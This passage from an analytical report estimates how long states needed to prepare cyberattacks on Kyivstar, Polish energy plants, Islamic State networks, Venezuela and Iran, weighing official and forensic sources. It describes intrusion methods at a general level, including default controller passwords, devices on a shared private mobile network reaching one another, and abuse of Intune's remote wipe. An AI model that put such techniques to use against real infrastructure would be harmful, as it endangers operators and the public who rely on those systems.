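Maschmeyer thinks an insider probably helped the hackers, and quotes Vitiuk as saying that Sandworm got in "through a company insider". In January 2024, Vitiuk was more cautious, saying that if an insider had helped, that person did not have high-level clearance, since the hackers had needed malware to steal other people's passwords in scrambled form.

The day after the attack, Komarov said that the hackers had used an employee's compromised account (Court, 2023, *Kyivstar CEO*). Two months later he still thought this likely, but he was not sure that a single employee was responsible, and Kyiv Post reported that one theory involved accounts shared with a service provider. Hackers can steal a login with a deceptive email, so a compromised account does not show that its owner helped them.

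Yevhen Karpyuk, the leader of a Ukrainian hacking group, makes the most specific claim, that Russian military intelligence bribed a Kyivstar employee. Militarnyi's *Leader of Ukrainian Hacking Group* reports that Karpyuk had spoken to someone who held a senior position at the company. His claim is second-hand, and the SBU has not published evidence confirming it. An insider at Kyivstar is possible, but a stolen login would explain most of the known facts equally well.

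### What the extra time bought

| | Viasat | Ukrtelecom | Kyivstar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | More than a year, according to Maschmeyer | About a month, according to Maschmeyer | About nine months or more, counted from the first known attempts |
| Access time | Half a day at most from the first known login; possibly much longer | Probably 32 days at most | About seven months or more |
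| Final-stage time | Hours | Unknown | Probably 12 days to six weeks |
| Order time | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Recovery | Days for the network; months for some customers | About 15 hours | Eight days |
| Spread | Tens of thousands of customers outside Ukraine | None known | None known to other networks |

In these three cases, victims took longer to recover when the estimated preparation was longer. This pattern would make sense if attackers used the extra time to reach more systems and build more damaging tools, but three cases are too few to establish it. Recovery times also depended on how easily each victim could repair its equipment. Viasat's customers had modems scattered across Europe, while Kyivstar could work on its own servers.

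Longer preparation did not consistently bring more control. The Viasat attack apparently took the longest to prepare and spread by far the most widely. Its attackers targeted equipment shared by customers in many countries, whereas Ukrtelecom and Kyivstar served mainly Ukrainians. The choice of target may explain the difference in spread better than the length of preparation does.

### Insiders in peacetime

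Maschmeyer calls the access to Ukrtelecom a unique opportunity that came from conquering territory. Unlike a state at peace with its target, an occupying army can seize work computers and other equipment, and it can question employees without worrying that one who refuses will warn the company. Maschmeyer cites Mandiant's observation, made while working for the Ukrainian gas company Naftogaz, that Russian operators were using data centres in occupied territory to get into corporate networks.

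It can still recruit people, and Maschmeyer himself points out that attackers can gain access through bribery or blackmail. The Dutch service reportedly had an agent inside Natanz in peacetime. Recent cases in Kyiv also show that Russia can find helpers in cities it does not control. *Ukraine's SBU Unveils Agents Who Illegally Activated 76 Starlink Terminals* (Savić, 2026) reports that the SBU accused unemployed residents of activating 76 Starlink satellite terminals for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which had recruited them through the messaging app Telegram. In October the SBU detained an 18-year-old over an attempt to activate another 148, according to *SBU detains 18-year-old suspected FSB agent in Kyiv* (Myronyshena, 2026).

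Those recruits did not need a job at the target, so their cases provide little evidence of how easily a state could recruit a network administrator. But an attacker may not need an administrator. If Vitiuk is right, even an insider with low clearance would have been enough to get the hackers into Kyivstar, a company with 3,500 employees. Kyiv Post reported that Ukrainian officials advised network providers in January 2024 to vet staff with access to their internal systems.

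A junior insider saves attackers less time than one might expect. The Kyivstar hackers took about six months to get from their first known foothold to full access, whether or not an insider helped them. On an office network connected to the internet, a stolen password can give hackers the same access as a junior employee, and they have often obtained one without recruiting anybody. An insider is much more useful when the target has no internet connection, as at Natanz, or when that person can already reach the system the attackers want to disable.

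### Whether recruiting counts

If a state recruits someone for the operation, the time spent recruiting counts as development time but usually not as access time. If the person was already working for the state's intelligence service, the state has something similar to pre-positioned access. A state without such a person would need extra time to find and persuade one, although its hackers could build their tools meanwhile.

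None of the three attacks shows how long that would take. At Ukrtelecom, the Russian army's advance apparently made recruitment unnecessary, so a state without troops in the target's country may not be able to repeat the attack in a month by the same means. It might be as fast with a stolen password, but the Ukrtelecom attack does not show whether it could.

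## The attacks on Polish energy plants in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and supply the leftover heat to nearby homes. No household lost heat or electricity. European governments blame Russia, which denies carrying out such attacks. The attackers had been inside some of the targets' networks for much longer than others.

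Most of the evidence comes from two reports by CERT Polska, Poland's national response team. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, covers the farms, the manufacturer and the larger of the two plants. The *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, covers the smaller plant, where investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

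| Target | Earliest trace | Access time | Result on 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heat and power plant | March 2025 | About nine months, if one attacker was responsible throughout | Security software blocked the wiper |
| Wind and solar farms | 8 December 2025 at some sites | At least three weeks at those sites | Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating |
| Smaller heat and power plant | 18 December 2025 | At least eleven days | A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped for a short time |

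### Nine months at the large plant

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Between March and May 2025, an intruder got into its office network and reached a domain controller, a server that manages users' accounts and permissions. Most of the computers the intruder browsed from there had "scada" in their names, the usual abbreviation for software that supervises industrial equipment. In the second half of July, the intruder copied the entire database of accounts. CERT Polska found no further activity until late in the year.

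Someone then logged in remotely through accounts that needed only a password, and stole the account database again. On the morning of 29 December, they used a domain controller to run a wiper called DynoWiper across the network. The plant's security software raised an alarm when the wiper began altering decoy files, and halted the damage on more than 100 machines. According to ESET, the security firm that made the software, the attackers changed the wiper twice that afternoon, but both new versions probably failed. They also tried to destroy data on the servers' disks directly.

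CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attacker was behind both periods of activity. It leans towards one patient attacker, because the first intruder studied the industrial systems and then went quiet after stealing the accounts. But MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, treats the access as continuous since March. The second theft of the database is a reason to doubt that there was only one attacker, since someone who already had the July copy would have had less need of another, although some passwords may have changed in between. If the second intruder was someone new, they may have had access for only a month or two before the wiper was used.

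Even if there was only one attacker, nine months is a poor estimate of the time the attack required. An intruder who controlled the domain controller in the spring could probably have deployed a wiper then. The first version of DynoWiper is timestamped 26 December, three days before its use, which fits CERT Polska's reconstruction of events. Most of the earlier months look like espionage, as they did in Albania.

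It is also unclear what the wiper would have achieved if it had worked. ESET found nothing in it aimed at industrial equipment, but acknowledges that the attackers may have had other tools for that. A plant can sometimes keep running after losing its office computers, as Saudi Aramco's oil operations did in 2012.

### Three weeks at the wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm connects to the grid at a substation, which usually has no staff and is supervised remotely by the regional grid operator. At every farm the attackers hit, the substation's firewall accepted logins from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska says that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, so one stolen login could have opened a large number of them.

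On 8 December the attackers changed settings on some of the computers that display a substation's status, so that they could later run programs on them remotely. On 25 December they scanned the network and tried to log in at every farm that used one particular make of controller. On 29 December they damaged whatever they could reach, partly with automated scripts. They made some controllers restart endlessly by loading corrupted software onto them, and deleted the files on others.

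The attackers had access to the farms with traces from 8 December for at least three weeks before the attack. The maximum is unknown because they reset every firewall on the day of the attack and destroyed most of the logs. The corrupted software carried a version number that none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained the original elsewhere and altered it beforehand.

The farms continued to generate electricity, which confused the people running them. Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, said in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia forged new cyber weapons to attack Ukraine. Now they're going international* that the farms' operators mistook the lost connection for a faulty device. The national grid operator, which was watching all the farms at once, noticed that something larger was happening.

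The attackers could probably have caused more disruption. CERT Polska thinks their access was enough to put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* reports that Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, thought the operation looked rushed. A more disruptive attack would have required tools made for each site, and in Dragos's view the attackers had left themselves little time to build them. The firm could not say why they had hurried.

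Dragos may be right, but attackers who only wanted to destroy equipment and alarm the Polish government would have left much the same traces as attackers who ran out of time to cause a blackout.

The attack on the manufacturer supports Dragos's view that the attackers took whatever opportunities they found. CERT Polska found no link between the manufacturer and the other targets. Someone had earlier stolen the company's firewall settings and posted them on a criminal forum. CERT Polska believes a language model wrote most of the script that the attackers used to damage the company's files. The script's method of overwriting files was apparently chosen for speed, but overwriting them completely would have been faster.

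### Eleven days at the smaller plant

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers reached it from a wind farm that had no business connection to it. Both sites communicated with a grid operator through a private mobile network, which works like an ordinary phone network but admits only the operator's own SIM cards. The wind farm's router and the plant's controller were both on this network. Devices on it could contact one another, so the attackers could search the network from the wind farm until they found the plant.

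CERT Polska reconstructed the following sequence.

| Date in December 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 | The attackers begin scanning the private network. From about this date they are also inside the plant's network, where they try and fail to log in to its firewall |
| 21 | They scan the plant's internal network |
| 22 | They apparently try to guess passwords for two computers, without known success |
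| 25 | They connect to three of the controllers that run the plant's equipment |
| 29, about 5:30 a.m. | They return to the plant's network |
| 29, about 7:00 a.m. | The plant's control systems are under attack |
| 29, about 7:30 a.m. | Staff start restoring equipment |
| 29, about 10:10 a.m. | The attackers' activity in the plant ends |

The attackers stopped the controllers and set passwords to keep the staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and the system that treats water for use in the plant shut down. Staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups. CERT Polska calls the outage short but does not give its length.

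Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the plant at first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. It reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because of the other attacks that day, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. Without those other attacks, this one might have been mistaken for an engineering fault, and other fast attacks with small effects may have been missed in the same way.

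### Testing the eleven-day figure

The eleven days from the first recorded scan of the private network to the shutdown are a minimum for how long the attackers had access to this plant. They corrupted the controller through which they had entered, and a laboratory could recover nothing from it. CERT Polska therefore relied on records from the mobile operator and the plant, and it does not say how far back these went. The logs of the wind farm's router survived the attackers' reset only because the router ran old software that kept them.

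When the attackers scanned part of the plant's network on 21 December, they began with the address of the server that supervised the machinery, whereas most scans work through the addresses in order. CERT Polska infers that they may have picked out valuable targets during earlier reconnaissance. They had been in the plant for about three days by then, which may have been long enough to find the server, so the scan doesn't establish that they arrived before 18 December.

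The attackers' other behaviour fits a recent arrival. They searched the private network broadly, tried and failed to get through the plant's firewall, and only then looked around inside. One of the usernames they tried belonged to a company that installs remote-control equipment at renewable energy sites, so they were apparently reusing what they had learned at the farms. They probably first entered the plant close to 18 December.

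It is not known when the attackers entered the wind farm's network, and this matters more. They had to control the farm's firewall and get into its router before they could scan anything. CERT Polska could not determine how they obtained the router's password, and the firewall's logs are gone. A planner who allowed eleven days for a similar operation would leave out the time needed for the break-in that made this one possible. Timing NotPetya without the break-in at the software maker would be the same mistake.

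The campaign as a whole lasted at least four weeks. CERT Polska's list of IP addresses the attackers used includes several that they used to log in to victims' networks in November, and they used at least one of these against more than one organisation. The campaign could have started much earlier, particularly if the same people were in the large plant's network in March.

Waiting may instead have lengthened the measured lead time. The Record describes eleven days of reconnaissance, but CERT Polska's evidence shows about a week of it, followed by three days with no recorded activity. If the attackers were ready on 25 December and held back so that they could strike everything at once, they needed only seven days at the plant. They may equally have spent the gap preparing, as the date on the wiper suggests they were doing for the large plant.

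The final-stage time was eleven days if counted from when the attackers reached the controller on the mobile network, which could already communicate with the equipment that ran the plant. It was four days if counted from Christmas Day, when they made their first known connection to the controllers they later stopped.

### Why it was quick

The attackers entered the plant through a controller that still had its default password. The controller could communicate with both the supervising server and the industrial equipment, so they did not need to move from an office network to the machinery. *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, an analysis by the network forensics firm Netresec, points out that attackers in this position need no software flaw because they can send the equipment ordinary commands to stop.

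The attackers only wanted to stop the turbine's controllers, so unlike Stuxnet's developers at Natanz, they did not have to learn how the machinery worked or hide the result from the operators.

The attackers could also reuse tools. At the plant, they altered ten network devices in the same way as at the farms, and the timing of their commands shows that they used a script. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* warns that small energy sites often share a standard configuration, so attackers can repeat at one site what worked at another.

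The large plant had security software that monitored its office computers and could stop an unfamiliar program while it was running. The smaller plant apparently had no such software. Nobody there noticed a week of scans and failed logins, and a stop command worked on the controllers whether it came from an engineer or an intruder. The difference in defences explains the results better than the time the attackers spent inside each network.

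The attackers failed to connect to several motor drives at the smaller plant because they looked for the control page in the wrong place, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance. A few more days of reconnaissance might have let them stop more of the plant.

CERT Polska surveyed organisations that used private mobile networks and found that letting devices contact one another was common in Poland. It believes the practice is widespread in other countries too. Until operators change this, other attackers might be able to move just as quickly, but only against sites that share a network with one they have already entered.

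### Whether it was a precise disruption

The attack on the smaller plant meets part of the definition. The attackers stopped important equipment in a power plant on the same morning as their other attacks, at a time of year when people most needed heat. The attack did not spread to anyone else.

The outage was too short to matter. The attackers tried to slow repairs by setting passwords and giving network equipment unreachable addresses, but the staff had usable backups and began restoring the plant while the intruders were still in its network. Ukraine's election commission had recovered from the 2014 attack in much the same way.

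The attackers also probably did not choose this plant. They seem to have searched a shared network for anything they could use and found a badly protected controller there. CERT Polska does not say whether they were looking for the plant. If they were not, eleven days is how long they took to find and disrupt some industrial site. A government that needs to stop one specific facility cannot count on finding it in such a search and would need extra time to look for a way in.

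The attacks on the farms and the large plant were no more precise. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but customers were unaffected. The wiper at the large plant failed.

Some officials have described the danger as much greater. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that the attack failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity. A Polish minister said it had come "very close" to causing a blackout. But Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that critical infrastructure was never under threat, according to the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure*.

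CERT Polska's findings support Tusk on the electricity grid. The British figure is close to the number of customers who get heat from the large plant, so it may describe a threat to heating. That threat could have been serious in midwinter, but no published evidence shows that the attackers could have cut off the heat.

### Which Russian service was responsible

ESET attributed DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. The wiper resembled one that Sandworm had used against a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025, and the attackers spread it through the network by a method the group often used. Dragos blamed the related group Electrum with moderate confidence.

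CERT Polska instead linked the attacks to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which belongs to Centre 16 of the FSB, because the hacked servers and routers the attackers operated from largely overlapped with equipment used by that group. It found the similarities between DynoWiper and Sandworm's earlier wipers too general to prove a connection, and could not say whether Sandworm had taken part.

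On 13 July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16. *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, accuses Centre 16 of sabotaging more than one heat and power plant in Poland. CERT Polska's August report did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant. But the attackers came through one of the wind farms and made the same changes to the same kind of equipment, so the attack was very probably part of the same operation.

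These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because ESET's attribution covers only the wiper. The firm could not see how the attackers first got in, and suggested that another group might have done the early work for Sandworm. It had seen one group do this in Ukraine in 2025, breaking into networks and then passing the access to Sandworm. The evidence for Centre 16 is stronger for the access than for the wiper, whose authorship remains open.

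If Centre 16 was responsible, the published access times may leave out a lot of preparation. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told The Kyiv Independent that Centre 16 had been getting into critical infrastructure around the world for 12 years and had never been seen to damage any. It may have entered some of the Polish networks long before anyone decided to attack them. Sandworm had a decade of experience with power grids. A state without either long-held access or that experience should not expect to match the eleven days.

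## American and Iranian operations timed to a decision, 2016 to 2026

Nobody outside Moscow knows when most of the Russian operations were ordered. The timing of American decisions is better documented, because officials have released planning papers, talked to journalists and, in 2026, announced the minute at which a president gave his approval. But they have published almost nothing about when their hackers first entered the networks they attacked. The American cases therefore show how soon a state can act once its leaders decide, but reveal little about the earlier work.

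### Glowing Symphony

In November 2016, US Cyber Command began Operation Glowing Symphony, a campaign to disrupt the Islamic State's online media and propaganda. Martelle (2018) arranged the planning papers in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* for the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that obtains and publishes government records.

| Date in 2016 | Step |
|---|---|
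| 12 April | Cyber Command sets out a general concept of its mission against the Islamic State |
| 5 May | An order creates a task force, ARES, to develop and use malware against the group's networks, computers and phones |
| 12 September | Planners complete the concept of operations, with objectives and measures of success |
| 7 October | Cyber Command reviews the planning |
| 8 November | A further order authorises the operation |
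| 9 November | Cyber Command issues its own detailed order |

The authorisation does not give the operation's start date, but other documents narrow it down. Cyber Command released its assessment of the first 30 days on 15 December, so the operation had begun by 15 November. According to an after-action briefing by U.S. Cyber Command (2016), the participants had an outdated version of the mission checklist at 1 p.m. on 9 November, which suggests the operation started that day.

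The order time was therefore between a day and a week if the authorisation counts as the order, or about six months if counted from the order that created the task force. Martelle mentions a still earlier order, given more than a year before the April briefing, to support the wider war against the Islamic State with cyber operations. The first effects came more than a year and a half after that order.

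None of these papers gives a date for the first entry into the Islamic State's networks, so the time spent gaining access cannot be separated from the time spent planning and building tools. Approval is easier to estimate, at roughly the eight weeks between the completed concept and the authorisation, or about a quarter of the seven months since the April briefing. The estimate is rough because the hackers may have continued preparing during those weeks and some consultation may have started earlier.

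U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment* describes the approval stage, although censors removed the dates. Cyber Command sent its concept to other agencies, briefed the Pentagon's policy office and the State Department, and held a conference to refine the targets. A military board confirmed that the Islamic State was a valid target, and the plan then went to the Department of Justice. Some agencies objected. Cyber Command's leaders could not settle all the objections themselves, so they took them to the Secretary of Defense, and senior officials from across the government then held a series of meetings. The plan changed during this process, and according to the assessment, the time it took prevented Cyber Command from carrying out the operation as first designed.

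The objections had some basis. Martelle cites a Washington Post report that the Islamic State stored material on equipment in many countries, including American allies, and that this troubled policymakers. Attacking a server in a friendly country can affect that country's companies or its own spying.

Cyber Command also blamed its own procedures. Before attacking a target, it had to check that no other American agency was using it for intelligence or planning something the attack would spoil. In the after-action briefing, Cyber Command called its procedures for these checks "too immature". Each mission also needed a legal review, a political assessment and an estimate of the intelligence the attack would sacrifice. Staff found the many meetings and briefings extremely time-consuming.

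Cyber Command considered the operation a success. It said that its forces had hit only approved targets and made the Islamic State lose time and resources, though some of the effects were temporary. In its *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment*, the command repeated that judgment but complained that policy still limited what it could do. Martelle points to some outside evidence in a study by Audrey Alexander of George Washington University, who found that English-language extremist activity on Twitter dropped markedly in November 2016 and did not recover in the following months. But that activity had been falling since February, and the Islamic State was also under military attack, so the hacking may explain only part of the drop.

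### Iran, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory airstrike but approved a cyberattack. Cyber Command launched it that night, hours after the loss of the drone (Nakashima and Sonne 2019, *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran*).

The United States began preparing the attack before Iran shot down the drone, so the shootdown affected when the plan was used but not why it was made. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (2019), the attack was a contingency plan developed over weeks, and officials had offered it to Trump after attacks on two oil tankers earlier in June. Nakashima (2019), in *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran*, cites two people familiar with the matter who gave a longer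 period of "weeks if not months".

Officials also changed their account of the target. In June they told reporters the operation had disabled computers controlling Iranian rocket and missile launchers. In August other officials called this inaccurate. They said Cyber Command had wiped a database that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military, used to track tankers in the Persian Gulf and choose which to attack. Chesney (2019), in *A Cyber Command Operational Update*, took the reversal as a reminder to be cautious about such reports.

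The August account is more detailed, but the senior officials who gave it had a reason to make the operation look good. They spoke partly to answer doubts inside the administration about whether the damage had been worth the "lost intelligence and lost access to a critical network". The United States could lose intelligence from the network only if it had already been spying there, so it almost certainly had access before the order, and probably before the plan, though how long before is unknown.

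If the August account is right, the disruption was precise, because Cyber Command destroyed a chosen database on the chosen night and nobody has reported that the damage spread to others. The officials were surprised at how long the effects lasted. The order time was at most a few hours. A database is also much easier to destroy than a centrifuge or a power grid, for the same reasons that office computers were easier targets in other operations.

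### Caracas, January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said most of the city's lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command, Space Command and others had layered "different effects" to clear a path for the helicopters.

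Neither man said outright that hackers had cut the power, but unnamed officials told The New York Times that American hackers had turned off electricity in the city, restored it within minutes and interfered with air defence radar. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* summarises that report. Some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured had no power for up to 36 hours. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s new ‘non-kinetic effects cell’ bolsters Gen. Caine’s goal* (2026) also lists handheld radios among the targets.

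The evidence suggests that physical damage, rather than a cyberattack, caused at least some of the outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes videos and photographs of at least three damaged substations, with large bullet holes, wrecked equipment, leaking oil and, at one site, fires. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, confirmed the substations' locations. Electricity and military experts who saw the footage thought this damage alone could have caused the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a security firm for the electricity sector, asked why anyone would need a cyberattack after shooting up the substations.

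The length of the outages also suggests broken equipment. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer and digital rights advocate, told CyberScoop that her colleagues in the country had seen very few areas where power went off and returned within minutes. Outages generally lasted a couple of hours. She also disputed that the blackout had been widespread.

Both accounts could be true. Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, suggested that hackers might have cut the power first and that gunfire then kept the Venezuelans from restoring it. *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, notes that Venezuela's electricity supply had also been failing for years, so some outages might have had no deliberate cause. If hackers did cut power to part of a capital city and restore it minutes later, that would be the most closely controlled attack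 on a power grid so far. The claim rests on the word of unnamed officials, and neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed it when CyberScoop asked.

If American hackers got into the grid or the radar network, no one has published when. RUSI considers it almost certain that the United States already had access to Venezuelan networks for intelligence. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber operations had produced the intelligence that let troops find Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). His statement confirms hacking before the raid, but he gave no dates and did not mention the power supply.

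The nearest thing to a lead time is an outside estimate from Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who used to direct operations for the American command in the Pacific. He thought the planners had probably needed months to find and prepare the cyber targets, but only days for the targets of bombs and bullets. He estimated months even though he considered the Venezuelan grid old, poorly defended and easy to attack, because hackers have to work out what each system does and whether they have a way into it.

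### Iran, February 2026

Eight weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, the Department of War's transcript of a briefing on 2 March, Trump's final order reached the military at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on 27 February, and major combat operations began nine hours and 37 minutes later, at 1:15 a.m. on 28 February.

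Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command had moved first, "disrupting and degrading and blinding" Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. If they waited for the final order, as the rest of the force did, the order time for the cyber operations was under ten hours.

But this order was the last of several. American forces had been moving into the region for 30 days, on the orders of the Secretary of War, to give the president the option of attacking. Caine also described the attack as the product of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets. He was speaking of the whole operation, including the bombing, so his statement doesn't show how long the hackers needed, but it does mean that no one started from nothing on 27 February.

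Cyber Command had also disrupted Iranian missile defences in June 2025, when American aircraft bombed the country's nuclear sites, according to earlier reporting cited in Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. The command's hackers would have learned something about those defences, although the Iranians may have changed them afterwards.

Israel's part in the war shows more clearly how access gained in advance lets attackers time an operation to the target's movements. According to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, the CIA learned where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be, and the allies changed the timing of the entire attack to catch him there. Israel already had access to Iranian security and traffic cameras, and someone disrupted mobile phone towers near his compound so that his guards would not receive a warning. A team that still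 had to break into the phone network could not have adapted to the new date.

It is harder to say how well the American cyberattacks worked. Caine claimed that they left Iran unable to see or coordinate, but bombs and missiles struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, including command centres. Separating the effects of the cyberattacks from those of the strikes is as difficult as it was for the Ukrainian blackout of October 2022, when missiles also hit the grid.

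In the first days of the war, former officials told Breaking Defense that they expected cyberattacks to matter less as it continued. One reason was that Iran might shut the Americans out of some networks and force them to find new ways in. Another was that breaking a system usually reveals the access used to break it. An attacker may therefore get a short order time only once from each foothold. Chesney reasonably adds, however, that a careful intruder keeps several ways into an important network and may lose only one.

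| Operation | Order time | Known preparation | Date of first access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing Symphony, 2016 | A day to a week after authorisation; about six months after the order to form the task force | Seven months of planning, tool-building and approval | Unknown |
| Iran, June 2019 | Hours | Weeks or months | Unknown, but almost certainly before the order |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Unknown | Months, by Montgomery's estimate | Unknown |
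| Iran, February 2026 | Under ten hours after the final order | Months to years for the attack as a whole | Unknown |

The American order times are short because the president was choosing from existing plans. There is no evidence in any of these cases that he named a target nobody had prepared and Cyber Command then disrupted it within days. It may have done so in secret, but the officials who described these operations wanted to advertise the command's abilities, so they had reason to mention it.

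### Iran's reply

Because Iran did not choose when the war started, its hackers had to respond with whatever access they had on 28 February or could get afterwards. Their response is therefore a better test of speed than the American attack.

Some of them acted quickly. By 2 March Jordan had reported stopping an Iranian cyberattack on its wheat storage systems. On 6 March Israel's National Cyber Directorate warned that attackers had entered several companies' networks and deleted servers and workstations, in some cases after logging in with real employees' credentials. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, quotes the warning in *Increased Risk of Wiper Attacks* (2026).

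The best-known attack came on 11 March, eleven days into the war, when hackers wiped devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. The number of devices is disputed. If Iran ordered the attack in response to the war, it took effect at most eleven days after the order.

The date of the attack does not show whether the hackers were inside Stryker before the war, because eleven days could have been enough to gain access and attack. Unit 42 describes how Handala, a supposed activist group that researchers regard as a front for Iran's intelligence ministry, was reportedly carrying out destructive attacks that month. The group tricked employees into giving up logins and then used Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their staff's computers and phones. Intune can erase a device remotely in case an employee loses it. An intruder with an administrator's login can use the same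 function on every device, without having to write or deliver a wiper.

An attack of this kind could take only days from the first stolen password. At TV5Monde, the attackers had an administrator account five days after they found a useful way in. But in Albania, Iranian hackers held access for 14 months before using it. A login stolen in 2025 would have worked as well as one stolen in March 2026. The Stryker attack is therefore weak evidence of a fast break-in, but reasonable evidence that Iran could find some large American company to damage within eleven days. It is not known whether Iran wanted to hit Stryker in particular or attacked it because it was an available target.

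### Why Iran did not do more

Many analysts had expected worse. In an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London asks why a state with experienced hackers and strong reason to retaliate achieved so little with them.

He accepts that restraint is part of the explanation. The war was unpopular in the United States, and Iran had good reason to leave American power and water systems alone, because a cyberattack that killed Americans might have turned opinion in favour of a larger war. But restraint cannot explain the weak results against Israel. Iran was already firing missiles at Israeli cities, so shutting down a power station there would hardly have been an escalation.

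Tuncdogan argues that Iran lacked prepared access to the systems that mattered. Serious effects depend on months or years of work before a crisis. A state that has not done this work must begin after fighting starts, when defenders are looking for intruders and will close off any server where they find one. Its attacks would then come late and achieve less than expected, and he notes that Iranian activity was slight at first and grew later. He contrasts Iran with the United States and Israel, which had spent many years building access inside Iran.

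The argument fits the record of other operations. A country caught without footholds should manage to wipe some office computers but fail to stop a power station, which is roughly what Iran did.

Yet the slow start has other possible causes. RUSI notes that internet access inside Iran was limited from the first days of the war, which would have hindered hackers working there. Israel also said that on 4 March it had bombed a compound containing the Revolutionary Guards' cyber headquarters, and the killing of Khamenei and other leaders may have left units without orders. Each of these would produce the same pattern as a lack of access, with little activity at first and more as the hackers recovered. The dates on which Iranian hackers entered the networks they later attacked would be better evidence. Tuncdogan would probably be right if most of those dates fell after 28 February, but if many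 fell earlier, Iran already had access and something else delayed its attacks.

There is also a selection problem, because Israel and the United States would have good reason to keep quiet about a successful attack on a military system during a war. Tuncdogan is careful to refer to "visible" effects.

### Whether Cyber Command is too slow

The months spent preparing Glowing Symphony have had a lasting influence on American commanders. Neslony (2026) says in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow* that the campaign against the Islamic State convinced senior leaders that cyber operations were inherently slow, and that they began planning without them. Neslony is a retiring Air Force officer who spent more than 20 years in offensive cyber operations and worked on military cyber policy at the White House.

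Neslony thinks the leaders were right about Cyber Command but wrong about cyber operations in general. The command inherited its habits from the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and can wait months for a better way in, so its force was built "around patience, not speed". He opens with a case in which the command had 30 minutes to locate an American hostage before her captors moved her, and he proposes that time as the standard for the whole force.

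The obstacle, in his account, is people. Cyber Command's operational force has about 6,200 members in 135 teams. Most of them can use tools that someone else has built but cannot alter one when it does not fit the target, so the operation stalls. Only a few dozen can write and adapt tools as they go. Neslony wants three changes:

- The best operators should turn their techniques into automated tools, including AI agents, that ordinary operators can use.
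- Recruits should begin in offence, move on to building tools and finish in defence, which he considers the hardest job. At present they start in defence.
- Commanders should approve certain kinds of cyberattack in advance and let the people nearest the fight decide when to use them, as the army does with specialists who call in airstrikes.

Glowing Symphony offers some support for the third proposal. If commanders had held authority in advance, they might have saved much of the eight weeks between the finished concept and the authorisation, though they would still have needed the five months before that. Delegation would also have denied other agencies the chance to object to attacks on servers in allied countries, and those agencies may have been right. Neslony accepts that some operations will always need approval from above.

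By 2019 approval was no longer the main constraint, at least when the president was involved. Trump approved the attack on Iran's shipping database on the day it took place. The Joint Staff has since tried to bring cyber operations into military planning earlier. In the six months before the Caracas raid it set up a "non-kinetic effects cell", a team that coordinates cyberattacks, jamming and similar measures with conventional operations. A general on the Joint Staff told senators that planners used to keep the people who did this work in a back room and ask them for little.

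Neslony also disputes the subversive trilemma, Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control. He accepts that it describes how Cyber Command has operated, but calls it a product of the command's design and "not a law of physics". He says the few dozen elite operators can deliver all three together, so a force with more people like them would escape the trade-off.

This would be a strong objection if he described an operation in which they had done so, with dates, but he doesn't, perhaps because he cannot. The successes he mentions are finding a target for special forces, supplying data to freeze a terrorist's bank accounts and gathering evidence for an indictment. These are valuable, but they all involve collecting information, and none required anyone to break a system and keep it broken, as the operations covered by Maschmeyer's thesis do.

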